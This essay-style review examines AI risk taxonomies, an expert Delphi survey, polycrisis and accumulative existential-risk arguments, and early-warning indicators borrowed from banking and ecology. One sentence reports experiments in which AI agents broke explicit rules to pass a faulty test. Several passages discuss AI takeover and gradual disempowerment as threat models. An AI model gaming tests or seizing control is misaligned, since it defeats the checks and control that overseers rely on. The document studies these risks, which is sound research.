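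A different cause can also change the category even when the damage is the same. Suppose a faulty update written by an AI coding tool, rather than an attacker, stops payments for just as long and costs shops and workers the same amount. Uuk and colleagues' economy category still covers the losses, but the case moves to "lack of capability or robustness" in the MIT repository and no longer clearly fits any of the Code's four risks. The Code's approach makes sense for a developer deciding which capabilities to test. A central bank preparing for an outage would learn more from a scheme that starts with what stops working.

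None of the schemes covers the later stages well, partly because AI has little to do with them. Once payments stop, missed wages could reduce trust much as they would if a flood had caused the outage. Evidence about those stages has to come mainly from research on banking, employment and politics.

### Attention and danger

A taxonomy built from published work may reflect what academics like to write about more than what is dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test of this. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the repository's 24 subdomains. The survey followed the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

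Experts rated each risk in their field by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level if governments and companies took no additional measures. The table lists the five risks they rated most severe and the share of the repository's documents that mention each one.

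| Risk | Documents that mention it | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 60% | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 41% | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 37% | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Counting mentions is a poor way to find out which risks experts fear most. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, ties for first in severity but accounts for only 1 percent of the repository's entries. Unfair discrimination appears in 63 percent of documents, more than any other subdomain, but is not in the top five for severity.

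The experts' fears are also only an indirect measure of danger. The top five risks differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The order also depends on what governments and companies do. With cost-effective countermeasures, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent for competitive dynamics but stays at 12 percent for environmental harm.

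These sources also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Slattery helped write Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, Uuk helped write the repository paper, and Slattery and Chin both helped write the expert survey. Records of real incidents, such as those in MIT's incident tracker, would provide a more independent check.

### Missing links and shared vocabulary

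A more serious objection is that a list of categories does not record what causes what. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository omits likelihood, severity and interactions between risks. The expert survey adds likelihood and severity but treats each risk separately. The experts rated finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes payment processors in that sector. The survey does not estimate how a failure of payment processors would affect other sectors.

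Adding the links afterwards is difficult, because separate probabilities do not determine how likely two events are to happen together. The survey gives cyberattacks and weapons a 21 percent chance of catastrophe and power centralisation an 18 percent chance. If those figures were exact, the chance of both could be anywhere from zero to 18 percent, and would be about 4 percent if the two were independent. Even a joint probability of 18 percent would not show whether one caused the other or something else caused both.

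The severity ratings may also reflect unstated assumptions about how one risk leads to another. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. One expert might include the political consequences of a cyberattack when rating its severity, while another might count only the immediate damage.

The main reply to this objection is that researchers need a shared vocabulary before they can study links. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" may mean keeping a model from leaking its training data or being free from government surveillance. "Systemic risk" is also ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for risks from widespread deployment and puts deliberate misuse in a separate category, while noting that categories can overlap. The Code of Practice includes cyber offence, which is deliberate misuse, among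 its systemic risks. Without a common scheme, two researchers could both report an increase in systemic risk while describing unrelated events.

Shared categories also make large comparisons possible. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes working with MIT researchers to classify more than 1,000 AI governance documents by features including the risks they cover. Such work can show which risks governments have neglected, even if nobody knows how those risks interact.

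The reply is right about the order of work, but it does not show that the existing categories are the right ones to use, since a category that works well for filing documents can be useless for tracing causes.

### From a list to a causal map

A causal map consists of variables joined by arrows, and each arrow means that a change in one variable causes a change in another. To make one from a taxonomy, researchers first have to replace the categories with things they can measure. "Economy" and "democracy" are too vague to use as variables. But the number of days without card payments can affect how many households fall behind on rent, and that can affect how many people trust the government.

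*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) divides broad categories of hazard into groups and then into specific aspects. For example, "capability" includes "agency", which includes "autonomy" and "persistence of intent". This taxonomy feeds into a risk assessment that is meant to produce probabilities. The aspects are closer to being measurable than most categories, but the capability branch describes AI systems and not the societies that use them.

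Researchers then have to identify a mechanism for each arrow and check whether a common cause explains the link. Rent arrears and distrust may rise together because a recession produces both, in which case an arrow from one to the other would be wrong. Researchers also have to record the delays and thresholds that the earlier model left out.

Finally, each arrow needs a weight, which is the coupling in the earlier model. Outside the economy, researchers have few records for estimating these weights. Similar events are also rare and happen in countries that differ in many ways, so researchers have to ask experts to estimate most of the weights on the map.

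To produce a weight, the experts also need to be asked a conditional question, such as how much more likely a severe loss of trust becomes if payments stop for a week than if they do not. The Delphi survey's question, how likely such a loss is, does not produce one. With 24 subdomains there are 24 × 23, or 552, possible arrows, and no panel could consider them all carefully. Drawing only 30 arrows sets the other 522 weights to zero, often without anyone having examined them.

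Errors in the weights multiply along a chain. If experts overestimate each coupling in a four-link loop by half, the calculated loop gain is about five times its true value (1.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 5.06). That could make a harmless loop look like one that amplifies shocks. Researchers can reduce this danger by stating which weights they measured and which they guessed, and by recalculating the results across each guess's plausible range. If backup payment systems remain the best protection throughout that range, the exact weights hardly matter. If another measure sometimes does better, researchers can find the weight that changes the answer and try to measure it first.

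## Whether many smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

Most of the harms in the taxonomies are survivable one at a time. Countries recover from cyberattacks, recessions and disinformation, for example. Some philosophers argue that enough of these harms together could still cause an existential catastrophe, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That would include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, or a dictatorship that never ended. This is a far higher bar than in the expert survey, where roughly a million deaths were enough to count as catastrophic.

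### Bales's three claims

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, splits the argument into three claims:

- *Harms*: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- *Interaction*: together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- *Catastrophe*: the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

The first claim is the easiest to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages or lost jobs, and the concentration of wealth and power, and the claim holds even if only some of them happen. Which harms count as "distinct" is partly a matter of convenience. He points out that one could treat disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday as separate harms, and asks only that the division be natural and useful.

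The second claim compares a total with a sum, so double counting is a risk. Suppose a disinformation campaign alone would do 10 units of harm, a cyberattack alone would also do 10, and the two together would do 50. Their interaction then accounts for 30. An analyst who asks how much harm the cyberattack adds once the campaign is under way gets 40, and one who asks the same about the campaign also gets 40. Adding these answers gives 80 instead of 50 because it counts the interaction twice.

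Bales says in a note that attributing harm needs care, but he doesn't give a method. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) face the same problem in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which describes four routes to disaster: misaligned AI, human misuse, failures within organisations and competitive pressure. The routes overlap, since competition can weaken the safeguards that would stop misuse, so Sienicki and Sienicki decline to combine them into one figure. Double counting can therefore ruin an estimate of the total, but it doesn't refute the claim about interaction, because the true figure of 50 in the example is still well above 20.

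### The three assumptions in late 2026

Bales makes his argument conditional on three assumptions about the coming decades, which he does not defend.

The first is that no single actor will dominate the world so completely that it can ignore everyone else's united opposition. He defines such dominance strictly, and thinks other powers could act as a check even during the years of American supremacy after the Cold War. This is the safest of the three assumptions. Power over AI is concentrated, but not in a single place. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes an industry in which a handful of American corporations control leading research, China is spending heavily on its own AI, and the European Union applies stricter rules than either the companies or Washington would choose.

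The second assumption, which looks the weakest, is that change will be slow enough for people to follow, at least with the help of AI tools and quicker institutions. When Bales finished his paper in February 2025, he could describe language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary, but this was out of date well before the end of 2026. Institutions have moved more slowly. The EU's rules on general-purpose models, for example, became enforceable only two years after the AI Act became law. AI also helps with AI research, which could speed up further development. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this feedback loop need not accelerate out of control, because computing power, experiments and human decisions can all slow it, and that a fast pace is dangerous only where existing safeguards fail to cover what is new. Bales meant to rule out radical change within weeks, days or hours. Nothing that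 fast has happened to society as a whole, so the assumption is under strain but has not failed.

Third, he assumes that AI agents will spread but will not have unlimited aims. The standard example of an agent with such aims is an imaginary AI that conquers the world for materials to make paperclips. He doubted that such agents would appear partly because tools supervised by people might outperform unreliable independent agents. That reason has weakened, since companies now run agents in teams. Vaid's experiments showed agents breaking explicit rules to pass a faulty test, but their only aim was to pass it, which is evidence of disregard for instructions rather than unlimited ambition. It would be hard to show that no future agent will have such ambitions, so the assumption remains uncertain.

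If an assumption failed, the world would be no safer, because a single dominant power or an agent with unlimited aims would be a more direct route to catastrophe. The slow build-up of smaller harms would matter less by comparison.

### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Bales gives a few examples of pairs of harms that could interact, such as hackers stealing the knowledge needed to build an AI-designed weapon. His main argument is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with problems of any kind, which makes every other harm worse. He describes four ways this could happen.

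He argues that unemployment and inequality can break the social contract, drawing on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people compete for elite positions, and those who fail have a reason to turn against the system. They find support among a resentful public, and the resulting unrest, which can include coup attempts, weakens the state.

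Dealing with repeated harm also uses up money, staff and attention. Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks, and a run of disasters can leave people poor and defeatist. Rich people can avoid much of the damage, for example by paying for a private hospital when a public one closes, so the people with the most power to act may have the least reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for a society to agree on what is wrong, let alone on what to do about it.

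A small calculation shows why a society's ability to repair damage matters so much. Let D be the damage that a society is carrying, h the new damage that arrives each year, and r the share of existing damage that the society repairs each year. Then

D<sub>next year</sub> = (1 − r)D + h

Damage (D) stops growing when repairs match new harm, which happens at D = h/r, where h is the new harm per period and r is the share of existing damage repaired per period. With invented values of h = 2 and r = 0.2, damage settles at 10. If collapse begins at 15, a society with these values could go on indefinitely and could also absorb a sudden shock of 3.

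Now suppose the harms wear down institutions, so that r falls to 0.1 while nothing else changes. Damage then rises toward 20. After five years it is about 14, and the same shock of 3 causes a collapse. Even without a shock, damage would cross the line in the seventh year.

Smaller harms accumulate if they arrive faster than people can repair them, not merely because there are many of them. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether r falls, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Covid showed that institutions can run out of capacity for months, which is different from losing it permanently. The historical work on inequality is closer to the evidence Bales needs because it describes a long decline, but the inequality it studies had other causes.

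### From severe harm to permanent harm

A society that loses most of its capacity might still rebuild it, so to show how an existential catastrophe could occur, Bales has to explain what would prevent recovery. He offers three speculative possibilities. He drops his assumptions here because he meant them to describe only how things start.

On the first route, power becomes extremely concentrated. A few people, companies or states get most of the benefit of AI. Surveillance and autonomous armies let rulers do without the cooperation they once needed, and institutions that might have stopped them are too weak or divided to act. Those in power then use it to stay in control.

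In the second route, which does not require a tyrant, organisations hand decisions to AI because those that refuse lose out to competitors. Eventually, AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. Many of these systems serve the narrow interests of one group, or pursue a measurable target such as GDP instead of the wellbeing it is meant to represent. People may see that the results are bad but be unable to change course, because any group that takes decisions back from AI on its own falls behind. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

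The third is the familiar fear that AI systems will seize control. Bales argues that an attempt would be more likely to succeed in a society already in polycrisis, because AI would hold more power from the start and people would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. He adds no new argument that AI systems would want to seize control.

The argument seems to contradict itself, because the four kinds of damage weaken states but a permanent dictatorship requires a very strong one. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to build a strong one. Either is possible, but each adds a step to the argument, and a worldwide catastrophe would require the strong states to prevail nearly everywhere.

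He mentions only in a note that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. AI would have to do much less damage for this to happen. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen apply the idea to present-day AI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). For many of the harms in the taxonomies, the claim that they are risk factors seems easier to defend than the claim that they could be catastrophic in themselves. For example, someone can hold that disinformation would hamper the response to a deadly pandemic without believing that it could end civilisation.

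### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, one superintelligent AI affects all of society at once, causing an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ends any prospect of recovery. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary systems each cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. The damage interacts and wears down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

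She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, people censor themselves because they expect to be watched, and criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure.

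Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order together. AI faults that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

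The scenario illustrates well how stresses can turn a bad week into a much longer crisis, but it has two weaknesses as support for the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh argues that once systems are fragile enough, a "modest perturbation" could bring them down, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is a very large one. It would be a disaster in a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the earlier accumulation of harms. The scenario also ends when irreversible collapse has become a serious possibility, so it leaves out the step that would turn a terrible catastrophe into an existential one.

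### Ord's single decisive event

Kasirzadeh presents Ord as a leading supporter of the decisive view. In the passage she quotes, he treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than several events whose harm adds up, and calls an existential catastrophe the moment at which humanity failed. Read strictly, this definition would exclude any catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms.

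Other passages from Ord suggest a looser reading. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects several of them. On climate change, Ord writes that present actions might lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and that the catastrophe would then date from when it was locked in. When he estimates risks for the next hundred years, he counts the point of no return rather than the final outcome. He also accepts that humanity could lose its potential without any visible disaster, for example by permanently giving up further technological progress.

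Most of the conflict disappears if the decisive event is a point of no return, because many small causes can lead up to such a point. Kasirzadeh's own definition includes a triggering event after which recovery is impossible. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes sudden systemic failures as decisive but notes that the underlying vulnerability builds up beforehand. The idea of a slow existential catastrophe is not new. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2002 how evolutionary pressures might slowly erode humanity's potential or core values, and called such an end a "whimper".

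The remaining difference is practical. Someone worried about a superintelligent AI would watch a few developers closely, while someone worried about accumulation would need to watch many parts of society and might not recognise the decisive moment when it came. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian takeover made possible by AI. People living through it could think it very likely to be permanent but could not know, because the regime might still fall. If an existential catastrophe is defined by how much value the future actually loses, they could not be certain that they had witnessed one.

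### Resistance, adaptation and offsetting effects

Jedlička makes the most direct criticism of accumulative scenarios, focusing on Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that in both, feedback only ever makes matters worse, and people accept the decline as if they could do nothing about it. Historically, people have often fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He also objects that the scenarios neglect differences between countries. European welfare states may absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese government can restrict deployment more tightly.

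Jedlička expects people to respond as damage becomes visible, which could raise r in the repair calculation, whereas Bales and Kasirzadeh describe ways in which r falls. Both can be right about different harms, since people resist harms they can see, like those of data centres, more readily than a hidden dependence on one payments provider.

The criticism is fair to the 2040 scenario, in which people riot but never organise to change anything. It is less fair to the underlying theory. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens resisting surveillance and the government responding with more of it. Resistance can evidently strengthen a feedback loop as well as weaken it. Jedlička does not think resistance guarantees safety either. He expects conflict over AI to turn violent in some cases, and thinks a failed uprising could entrench the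 existing order for decades. Citing survivorship bias, he also warns that although societies have often escaped technological traps, they may not escape one involving machines more intelligent than people.

Some interactions reduce harm without any organised resistance. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that also prevents other harms. He also acknowledges that AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, detect phishing and disinformation, and make governments more capable. A government with better tools could repair damage faster, which would raise r directly.

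Bales gives the same reply each time. He wants to understand the cases in which AI goes badly wrong, and in those cases he expects the harmful effects to dominate. This is a reasonable way to choose what to examine, but it makes the claim that harmful effects dominate partly true by selection, because it limits attention to futures in which the bad interactions outweigh the good ones. It does not show how many futures are like that. Bales says that his model requires AI's benefits not to prevent the harms. He calls this plausible but does not argue for it, citing lack of space.

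### Whether a collapse would be permanent

The best objection to the third claim is that past civilisations collapsed and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh raises this objection and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a local failure can quickly become global. Her example is Covid, which disrupted economies and supply chains around the world within months.

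Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. Covid disrupted economies worldwide and they recovered, so it is an awkward example of lasting collapse. A better reply is that earlier collapses left other societies standing, which could preserve knowledge and trade with the survivors, whereas a global collapse might leave nobody outside it. Even that would only make recovery slower or less likely. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that populations are widely dispersed and live in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. They ask for a separate argument at each step from the first failure to the permanent outcome, because evidence for one step doesn't support the next.

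Bales's argument is stronger here, because his first two routes do not depend on a collapse. A ruler with unprecedented surveillance has the means and the motive to prevent recovery, and competition can keep organisations dependent on AI even when most people would prefer otherwise. These mechanisms could make the loss permanent, but they have not been tested over the length of time that permanence would require, and Bales says only that humanity's potential may be lost *if* the concentration of power lasts. However, Ord's definition allows for a remote chance of recovery, so Bales would have to show only that recovery was very unlikely.

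### Plausible is not the same as probable

Bales claims that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He says he has not shown that it is more likely than not, or even that it calls for preventive measures. He compares his approach to NASA's before a space mission, when engineers examine possible failures without arguing that they will happen.

The difference is large because each claim depends on the ones before it. Suppose someone gives the first claim a 90 percent chance, the second a 50 percent chance if the first is true, and the third a 2 percent chance if both are. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.9 percent. If the third figure were 20 percent instead, the result would be 9 percent. These numbers are invented, since Bales offers none, but they show that the answer depends mostly on the third claim, for which there is the least evidence. Given what is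 at stake, the danger would deserve study at either figure, but a 9 percent chance would justify far more money and disruption than a 0.9 percent chance.

Kasirzadeh goes somewhat further. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one, and wants researchers to give both equal attention. She may be right, but as much because the decisive hypothesis is uncertain as because hers is strong. She recommends testing the idea with computer simulations. Until researchers have run them against real data, the main support for a complete path to catastrophe is a hypothetical scenario. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which later extended the idea to everyday chatbot use, describes its own scenario as illustrative, not as evidence.

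Bales suggests that his work and Kasirzadeh's reinforce each other because they use different evidence and describe different mechanisms. This is true of the claim that harms can interact and leave a society less able to cope, but much less so of the claim that the damage would be permanent, for which Kasirzadeh relies on interconnection and Bales on conditional speculation.

Kasirzadeh also considers whether the accumulative model is too complex to be useful. She argues that complexity is a reason to monitor many domains together and look for the thresholds at which damage becomes dangerous. But she leaves open where those thresholds lie and which signals would show that a society was approaching one. In the repair calculation, damage of 14 was alarming only because collapse began at 15. An observer who could measure the damage but didn't know the threshold could report that things were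 getting worse, but not how much time was left.

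## What counts as an early-warning sign

An early-warning sign is a measurable change that indicates a later harm is more likely than people had thought. Many measurements change before a crisis and look like warnings afterwards. Economists and ecologists have spent decades trying to identify the useful ones, mostly by studying banking crises, currency crises and ecosystem collapses.

### Four properties

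The value of a warning sign depends on four properties:

- *Hit rate*: the share of crises that the indicator signals in advance.
- *False alarm rate*: the share of periods without a coming crisis in which it signals one anyway.
- *Lead time*: the time between a usable warning and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm cheaply any more.
- *Attribution*: evidence that AI, and not something else, caused the change.

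Financial supervisors often don't need to know what caused a warning sign, since a lending boom is worrying whatever started it. People who monitor AI do need to know, because the cause affects the remedy. Suppose call centres cut a tenth of their staff in a year when they adopted chatbots and interest rates also rose. If higher interest rates caused the cuts, slowing the adoption of chatbots would save few jobs. Comparing these call centres with similar ones that did not adopt chatbots would help identify the cause, but would leave less time to act.

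Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the harm, a coincident indicator during it, and a lagging indicator after it. In the hypothetical attack on the payments provider, the share of firms that rely on the provider is a leading indicator, failed card payments are a coincident one, and bankruptcies among shops are a lagging one. The same indicator can lag one harm and lead another. Unpaid wages, for example, follow the outage but come before the loss of trust in government.

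### What an alarm means when crises are rare

Suppose a crisis has a 2 percent chance of starting in any given year, and an indicator has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Over 1,000 years, the indicator would catch about 16 of 20 crises and give false alarms in about 98 of the 980 quiet years. Only 16 of the 114 alarms would be real, so the chance of a crisis after an alarm is about 14 percent.

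That is seven times the usual chance, but much less than the 80 percent hit rate might suggest. A perfect hit rate would raise the chance only to 17 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent instead would raise it to 62 percent, because nearly all the errors are false alarms in quiet years.

A second indicator can also help. Before any alarm, the odds of a crisis are 2 to 98. An alarm is eight times as likely before a crisis as in a quiet year (80 percent against 10), so it multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the chance of a crisis to about 14 percent. If a second indicator has the same rates and makes its errors independently, its alarm multiplies the odds by 8 again, and the chance rises to about 57 percent. A second indicator based on the same data adds much less. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms and still detects 80 percent of crises, the chance rises only to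 about 21 percent. Waiting for both alarms also means missing more crises, because two independent indicators would both give an alarm before only 64 percent of them.

### Where to set the threshold

Most indicators are continuous measures, so someone has to choose the level that counts as an alarm. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, 2018) illustrates this choice with the British credit gap, the amount by which private debt, as a share of GDP, exceeds its long-run trend. With a threshold of 9 percentage points, the gap gave a signal in the three years before both the 1991 and the 2007 crises, along with some false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but one above 11.5 points would have missed the 2007 crisis.

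Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Researchers can use this area to compare indicators without first agreeing on a threshold.

The best threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, use a simple model in which regulators can make banks hold extra capital, which costs something every time but reduces the damage if a crisis comes. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if

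chance of crisis × share of damage avoided × cost of crisis > cost of acting

If a crisis has a 14 percent chance of occurring and a measure would halve the damage, regulators should act if the measure costs less than 7 percent of the full damage. A warning can therefore justify an inexpensive measure even when a crisis remains unlikely. Drehmann and Juselius add that regulators rarely know these costs, and that realistic estimates vary enough to support almost any balance between missed crises and false alarms.

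### How early is early enough

Drehmann and Juselius argue that a signal has to arrive at least one and a half to two years before a banking crisis to be effective. International rules give banks a year to raise extra capital, data arrive late, and officials usually watch a trend for a while before reacting. If a signal comes 24 months before a crisis, but the data are three months old and banks need 12 months to raise the capital, officials have nine months to decide.

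A signal can also come too early. Booms are popular, and a regulator who intervenes many years before anything goes wrong will meet resistance and claims that "this time it's different". Drehmann and Juselius therefore set an upper limit of five years' warning. They also want signals to persist, since officials would get conflicting guidance from an indicator that switches on and off.

In their data on 25 crises in 27 economies, the debt service ratio, the share of income that goes on interest and repayments, was most accurate in the last year before a crisis. The credit gap gave consistent signals up to five years ahead. Property prices were most informative two to three years ahead and less reliable closer to the crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that property prices often slow or fall shortly before a crisis, which can look like a healthy correction at the time. Drehmann and Juselius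 also favour the credit gap and the debt service ratio in the published version of their paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013).

### Critical slowing down

Most of these indicators come from experience of earlier crises. Critical slowing down offers a way to look for danger without that experience. The idea is that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small shocks, as the ball in the earlier picture rolls back more slowly when its basin gets shallower.

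A simple model shows what an observer would see. Let x(t) be the system's distance from its normal state at time t, and let

x(t + 1) = a x(t) + noise

where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step, and the noise is a fresh random shock at each step. If *a* is 0.5, an eighth of a disturbance is left after three steps. If *a* is 0.9, nearly three-quarters is left. When *a* reaches 1, disturbances no longer fade.

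Old disturbances that fade slowly pile up on top of new ones, so the system also fluctuates more widely. The variance V measures how widely. Each step keeps a<sup>2</sup> of the old variance and adds the variance of the noise, so in the long run V = a<sup>2</sup>V + noise variance, which gives

V = noise variance / (1 − a<sup>2</sup>)

When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold, from 1.33 to 5.26 times the noise variance. Autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next, equals *a*, so it rises too. An observer can therefore look for growing variance and autocorrelation without disturbing the system.

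*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) makes the best-known case for this approach. Slowing down provably occurs in any continuous model that approaches a common type of tipping point, and in many models it begins long before the tipping point. Controlled experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed that slowing down occurs. One study reviewed in the paper found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the Earth's past climate. Another found that the variance of electrical activity in the brain could rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. The signals do not depend on the details of the system, which makes them attractive where nobody understands the mechanism or has seen many collapses.

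Scheffer and colleagues do not claim that the signals can predict when a system will collapse. A shock can cause a collapse well before the system reaches its tipping point, and a large enough shock can do so even if the system has not weakened at all. In the payments case, recovery times after small outages might show whether the country could absorb a large one, but they would not predict the attack.

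### Systems chosen because they collapsed

Researchers picked the eight periods in the climate evidence because an abrupt change followed, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that this can make the signals look better than they are. Their title refers to a California trial in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. The defendant matched, and the lower courts convicted him, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968. Several people in a large city might match, so a match is weak evidence of guilt. Treating the 80 percent hit rate in the earlier example as the chance of a crisis is the same mistake.

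To test the idea, Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so none of the populations was drifting towards a tipping point. Some still collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings selected 266 of these and examined the data from before each collapse. Many showed rising variance and autocorrelation, more often than otherwise identical populations that survived.

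This happened because a population that collapses by chance has to move far from its normal size in a short time. Its last steps all go in the same direction, which raises both measures. Boettiger and Hastings do not count these signals as correct, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still far more likely to recover than to collapse when an observer would have made the forecast. Many other populations start to decline in the same way but recover, and a historical record of collapses leaves them out.

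The experiment weakens any evidence that comes only from collapses, but it does not refute critical slowing down, since its systems were not approaching a tipping point. Experiments with many copies of a system avoid the bias because researchers can count the copies that survive. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to the 266 populations. It gave no false signals, although they warn that such models are not immune to the bias. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they found that the usual statistics could be unreliable even in a best-case scenario, and recommended estimating an ROC curve from the available data before relying on a signal.

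Later work has added to the doubts. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) describes fairly simple ecological models that collapse without the usual signals. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals without ever tipping. Field data have also been disappointing, as the title of *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) indicates. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for beehives. That study treated as a separate question whether the signals distinguish colonies that later collapse from those that survive.

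*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that rising variability preceded all the known financial market crashes it examined, but slowing down did not. Variability also rose seven other times without a crash following. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating such signals as hypotheses to investigate further, which seems to be the most that the evidence supports.

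### The record in currency crises

Economists have tested warning systems on crises that happened after the systems were built, which is a much harder test than explaining old ones. In 1998, Graciela Kaminsky, Saul Lizondo and Carmen Reinhart published an influential warning system for currency crises. According to *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999), the system counted a month as a crisis if a combined measure of the currency's fall and the country's loss of foreign reserves was more than three standard deviations above its average.

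Kaminsky and colleagues tracked 15 monthly indicators, including exports, bank deposits and the exchange rate's deviation from its trend. For each indicator, they chose the threshold that produced the fewest false alarms relative to correct ones, counting an alarm as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months. Kaminsky then combined the indicators into a score, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, and converted the score into a probability by checking how often crises had followed similar scores.

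Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the system on data from 23 countries up to April 1995 and tested how well it would have predicted later crises, especially the Asian crisis of 1997. The table gives their monthly results. Any estimated probability above 25 percent counts as an alarm.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
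| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The hit rate was 25 percent (31 of 122) and the false alarm rate was 15 percent (52 of 338). Of the alarms themselves, 63 percent were false (52 of 83), a figure that reports on warning systems sometimes quote and that is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate. The system still did better than guessing, because a crisis followed 37 percent of alarms and only 24 percent of the months without an alarm. It also benefited from crises being common, with more than a quarter of the months falling within two years of one. If the chance of crisis were 2 percent, an alarm with the same hit and false alarm rates would raise it to only about 3 percent.

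The two other models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts. International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff began tracking several models in 1999, and *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports mixed results. One long-horizon model forecast better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from private firms generally did poorly.

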